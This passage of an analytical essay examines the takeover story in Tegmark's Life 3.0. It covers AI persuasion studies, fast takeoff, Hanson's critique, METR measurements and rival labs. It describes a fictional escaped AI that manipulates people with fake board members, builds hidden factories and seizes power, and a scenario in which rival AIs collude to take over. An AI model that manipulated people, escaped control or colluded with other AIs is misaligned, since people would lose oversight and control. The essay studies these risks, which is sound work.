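A one-point shift might decide a close election, but it wouldn't produce landslides around the world. If the effect kept growing by one point every eight weeks, which the experiment didn't test, the Omegas would gain six or seven points a year. Unlike the chatbot, they also spend about two years earning people's trust and can push the same message through news, entertainment and education. Prometheus is also far more capable than any model in these experiments.

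The Omegas don't rely on argument alone, either. In the prelude, the poorest half of the world's population earns only about 4 per cent of global income. Doubling their income would therefore cost about 4 per cent of the world total, and the Omegas' companies can win these people's loyalty by sharing a modest part of their profits. Jobs, schools and clinics might win more support for the seven slogans than persuasive videos could. The experiments don't measure how much political support someone could gain this way.

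In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use a superhuman persuader, the results should be visible in the real world, but he finds no sign of them. Rival campaigns with similar tools might cancel each other out, though. The Omegas have no such opponent, so their success depends partly on whether they could keep their technology to themselves.

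The experiments are less directly relevant to the loss-of-control branch. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The escaped Prometheus relies heavily on manipulation, as when it fills a board meeting with people who don't exist. Tegmark's account of its takeover also mentions no elections. Prometheus needs customers to buy its games and employees to accept its jobs, but it doesn't need either group to change its politics. Once the hidden factories are running, it no longer needs anyone's support.

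## What the story assumes: a sudden leap and no rivals

Prometheus can build its factories undisturbed because nobody else has a machine that could compete with it. The plot therefore depends on a fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome, two features that Tegmark acknowledges in the chapter 4 section "Slow Takeoff and Multipolar Scenarios."

A fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome more likely because it makes a head start more valuable. Suppose two teams follow the same path and the second is 30 days behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 6 per cent ahead. If it doubles every day, the leader is ahead by a factor of about a billion (2³⁰) and can finish its takeover before the second team catches up. Tegmark writes that if the takeoff had taken decades, other companies would have had ample time to catch up.

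Rivals would also have ruined the Omegas' finances. If several companies owned software that could do Mechanical Turk tasks, competition would push the price of those tasks to almost nothing. Tegmark says the same of all the Omegas' ways of making quick money, so the incomes in both branches depend on a monopoly.

### The first day

The Omegas launch Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has finished its first redesign, version 2.0, which is slightly better but still below human level. Version 5.0 is running by 2 p.m. and far exceeds the Omegas' benchmarks. By nightfall they have version 10.0, which can do about half of Mechanical Turk's task categories acceptably well.

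New versions arrive at a fairly steady rate. The first redesign takes an hour and the next three take four hours in total. If progress is accelerating, as it seems to the Omegas, the later redesigns must be bigger improvements than the first.

Tegmark takes his account of the mechanism from Bostrom, who weighs optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into making an AI smarter, against recalcitrance, the difficulty of the task. Bostrom's formula divides one by the other:

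rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

While people do the work, optimization power grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, optimization power grows with the AI's intelligence, and how fast that intelligence grows depends on how recalcitrance changes. The table shows three cases for an AI that starts with an intelligence of 1 and at first gains 0.1 an hour. The numbers are illustrative, *I* is intelligence, and *k* is a constant, here 0.1.

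| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Growth | After 5 hours | After 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | *k* | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Stays constant | *kI* | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | *kI*² | Faster than exponential | 2 | 10 |

In the first case, a matching rise in difficulty cancels each gain in the AI's ability. In the last case, the formula gives an infinite value after ten hours, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then. Tegmark compares the constant case to a population explosion or a nuclear chain reaction. He reports that Bostrom gives arguments for recalcitrance either rising or falling near the human level, and keeps both possibilities open.

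Exponential growth can still be slow if each doubling takes years. Tegmark argues that the doubling time depends mainly on whether the AI can improve through new software, which might take seconds or hours to write, or needs new hardware, which might take months or years to build. Prometheus needs only software at first because the Omegas have made up for poor programs with vast amounts of computing power. This hardware overhang lets it improve many times over on the same machines. Tegmark also describes a content overhang. The stored copy of the web contains far more than version 1.0 can understand, so later versions already have plenty to learn from.

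### The cost of an hour's work

The loop also has to be affordable. In the section "What Will Actually Happen?", Tegmark imagines a first human-level AI that costs $1 million for every hour of human-level work. It would make headlines, but nobody would use it to improve itself, because human programmers would be much cheaper. They would have to cut the cost to $100,000 an hour, then $10,000, and so on until it was far below their own wages. The company could then lay them off and spend the money on computing. The AI would cut costs further, which would pay for more AI work, and the intelligence explosion would begin.

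Prometheus must already meet this condition on Friday morning, when it does the equivalent of thousands of person-years of programming in the time the Omegas take to drink a Red Bull. At 2,000 working hours a year, even 1,000 person-years come to 2 million hours. That much work would cost $2 trillion at $1 million an hour and $2 million at $1 an hour, and a secret team inside one company could afford only something near the lower price. The leap therefore looks sudden partly because the story begins after the cost has fallen. In Tegmark's own example, it falls gradually and after the headlines.

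### Hanson's critique

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the book never justifies the leap. In *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he uses "foom" for a scenario in which AI quickly redesigns its own software and pulls far ahead. He argues that this requires a simple, general method that makes a computer better at improving its overall intelligence before it is good at any particular task. The improved computer must then be able to learn almost any skill with modest data and hardware. One small team must also find this method and keep it secret.

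Hanson sees little precedent for a sudden leap that leaves rivals behind. He argues that people don't first become generally clever and then pick up particular skills. Students mostly learn specific things, and many can't apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. Technology has mostly advanced gradually, with leading teams only modestly ahead, and he quotes Tegmark's own remark that AI progress has looked "fairly steady" to him. The nearest precedent Hanson finds for a general ability that changed everything is the human capacity to talk, reason and copy one another. Even that didn't appear suddenly, and people needed roughly a million years to take over the planet.

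Hanson gets one detail wrong when he writes that Prometheus learns its first jobs without vast amounts of hardware. Tegmark does give it that hardware, which makes the first day somewhat more believable but doesn't explain why a redesign should produce such large gains.

Tegmark treats both the sudden leap and the lack of rivals as disputed, and he spends the rest of the chapter on slower takeoffs and worlds with many powers. Hanson is "underwhelmed" by the book's arguments and sees little reason to give much weight to Tegmark's suspicion that simple, powerful designs are waiting to be found. He also points out that a team with a fast enough method would stay ahead, but that this doesn't show whether such a method exists.

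Tegmark and Hanson disagree about what to do under uncertainty. If AI improves gradually, people can mostly wait for concrete problems and fix them, as Hanson thinks they usually have with other technologies. If it might leap suddenly, they have to prepare before they see anything go wrong. Tegmark's argument only requires a leap to be likely enough to justify preparing, which is a much weaker claim than the one Hanson finds unsupported. But it still requires an estimate of the odds, which the book doesn't give.

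A unipolar outcome could also happen without a leap. In chapter 5, Tegmark asks why a balance between several superintelligences should last for thousands of years, and suggests that whoever believed they had the strongest one might be tempted to strike first. He also sees a long historical trend towards coordination over larger distances as transport and communication improve. Hanson replies that such a slow trend is no reason to expect one AI to take over quickly. That seems right, but it doesn't address the danger of a first strike.

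The language models developed since 2017 offer some support to each man. Training on enormous amounts of varied text has produced systems that can program, translate and answer questions in almost any field, so a fairly general method does exist. But the method needed huge quantities of data and hardware, and several companies have used it successfully, which is closer to the history Hanson describes.

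### How fast is AI improving now?

AI is now improving much faster than it was, though nothing resembling the Omegas' Friday has happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the newest tasks.

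The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear how much these tasks reveal about the work an AI would have to do to improve itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. A program that can check its own code still needs a way to decide which research is worth doing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.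 At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A second measure, pretraining loss, shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it to be a useful assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses results that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on text from the company's own code. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

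This could be the beginning of an intelligence explosion, or it could have a more mundane cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Gains from catching up would soon run out, whereas gains from self-improvement would continue, so the next few models should help show which explanation is right.

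The most direct evidence about Good's feedback loop comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, and attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

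Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so she puts the labour currently needed at perhaps ten times as much.

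In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is rising, but AI labour has so far grown fast enough to overcome it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He agrees that more capable models have supplied a great deal of extra research labour, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Tegmark's hardware overhang raises the same question of how far better software can go before further progress requires more chips.

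AI may also deserve less of the credit. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that AI agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and might be the result of adopting the same technique later. If so, there is no reason to expect the technique to accelerate progress further.

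Some forecasters nonetheless expect an explosion soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even on this forecast, what Prometheus does in a weekend would take months, but that might not be long enough for governments to respond.

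### Rivals and secrets

The Omegas have no close competitor, whereas today's leading developers have several. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best public models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured a longer delay in cybersecurity, the skill an escaping Prometheus would need first.

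A 93-day lead gives little advantage at present. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leader can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as those a rival 93 days behind can complete. But if the doubling time fell to one week, the same lead would make that ratio about 10,000. The advantage from a lead depends on how fast the leader is improving, so close competition today is weak evidence against a unipolar outcome later.

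Competition has also hurt profits less than Tegmark supposed it would for the Omegas. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one index, at 60 per cent of the price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes fears that cheap alternatives will destroy the leading companies' margins, but puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A company can evidently earn a fortune without a monopoly, though this doesn't show that it could double its money every day.

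The Omegas' secrecy is harder to compare with current practice. They hide the fact that Prometheus exists. Today more than a billion people use AI products, so competitors and governments can see roughly what the technology can do. But the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. Raschka's comparison covers only public models, so the gap between the best open model and the best model anywhere is probably larger than 93 days.

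Companies also guard evidence about how fast they are moving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the loss figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki published them anyway, to help the industry agree on safety limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve and wrote that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Outsiders therefore know that these projects exist and can follow some of their progress, but they might not learn of a sudden leap until the company chose to tell them.

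AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, relaxes both of Tegmark's assumptions. Its takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, takes most of a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that real progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75 per cent. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

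The scenario also has a close race between a fictional American company and a Chinese rival that steals one of its models. Neither side can be as patient as the Omegas, because each fears that the other will overtake it if it stops to fix a safety problem. In one of the two endings, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal and take over together.
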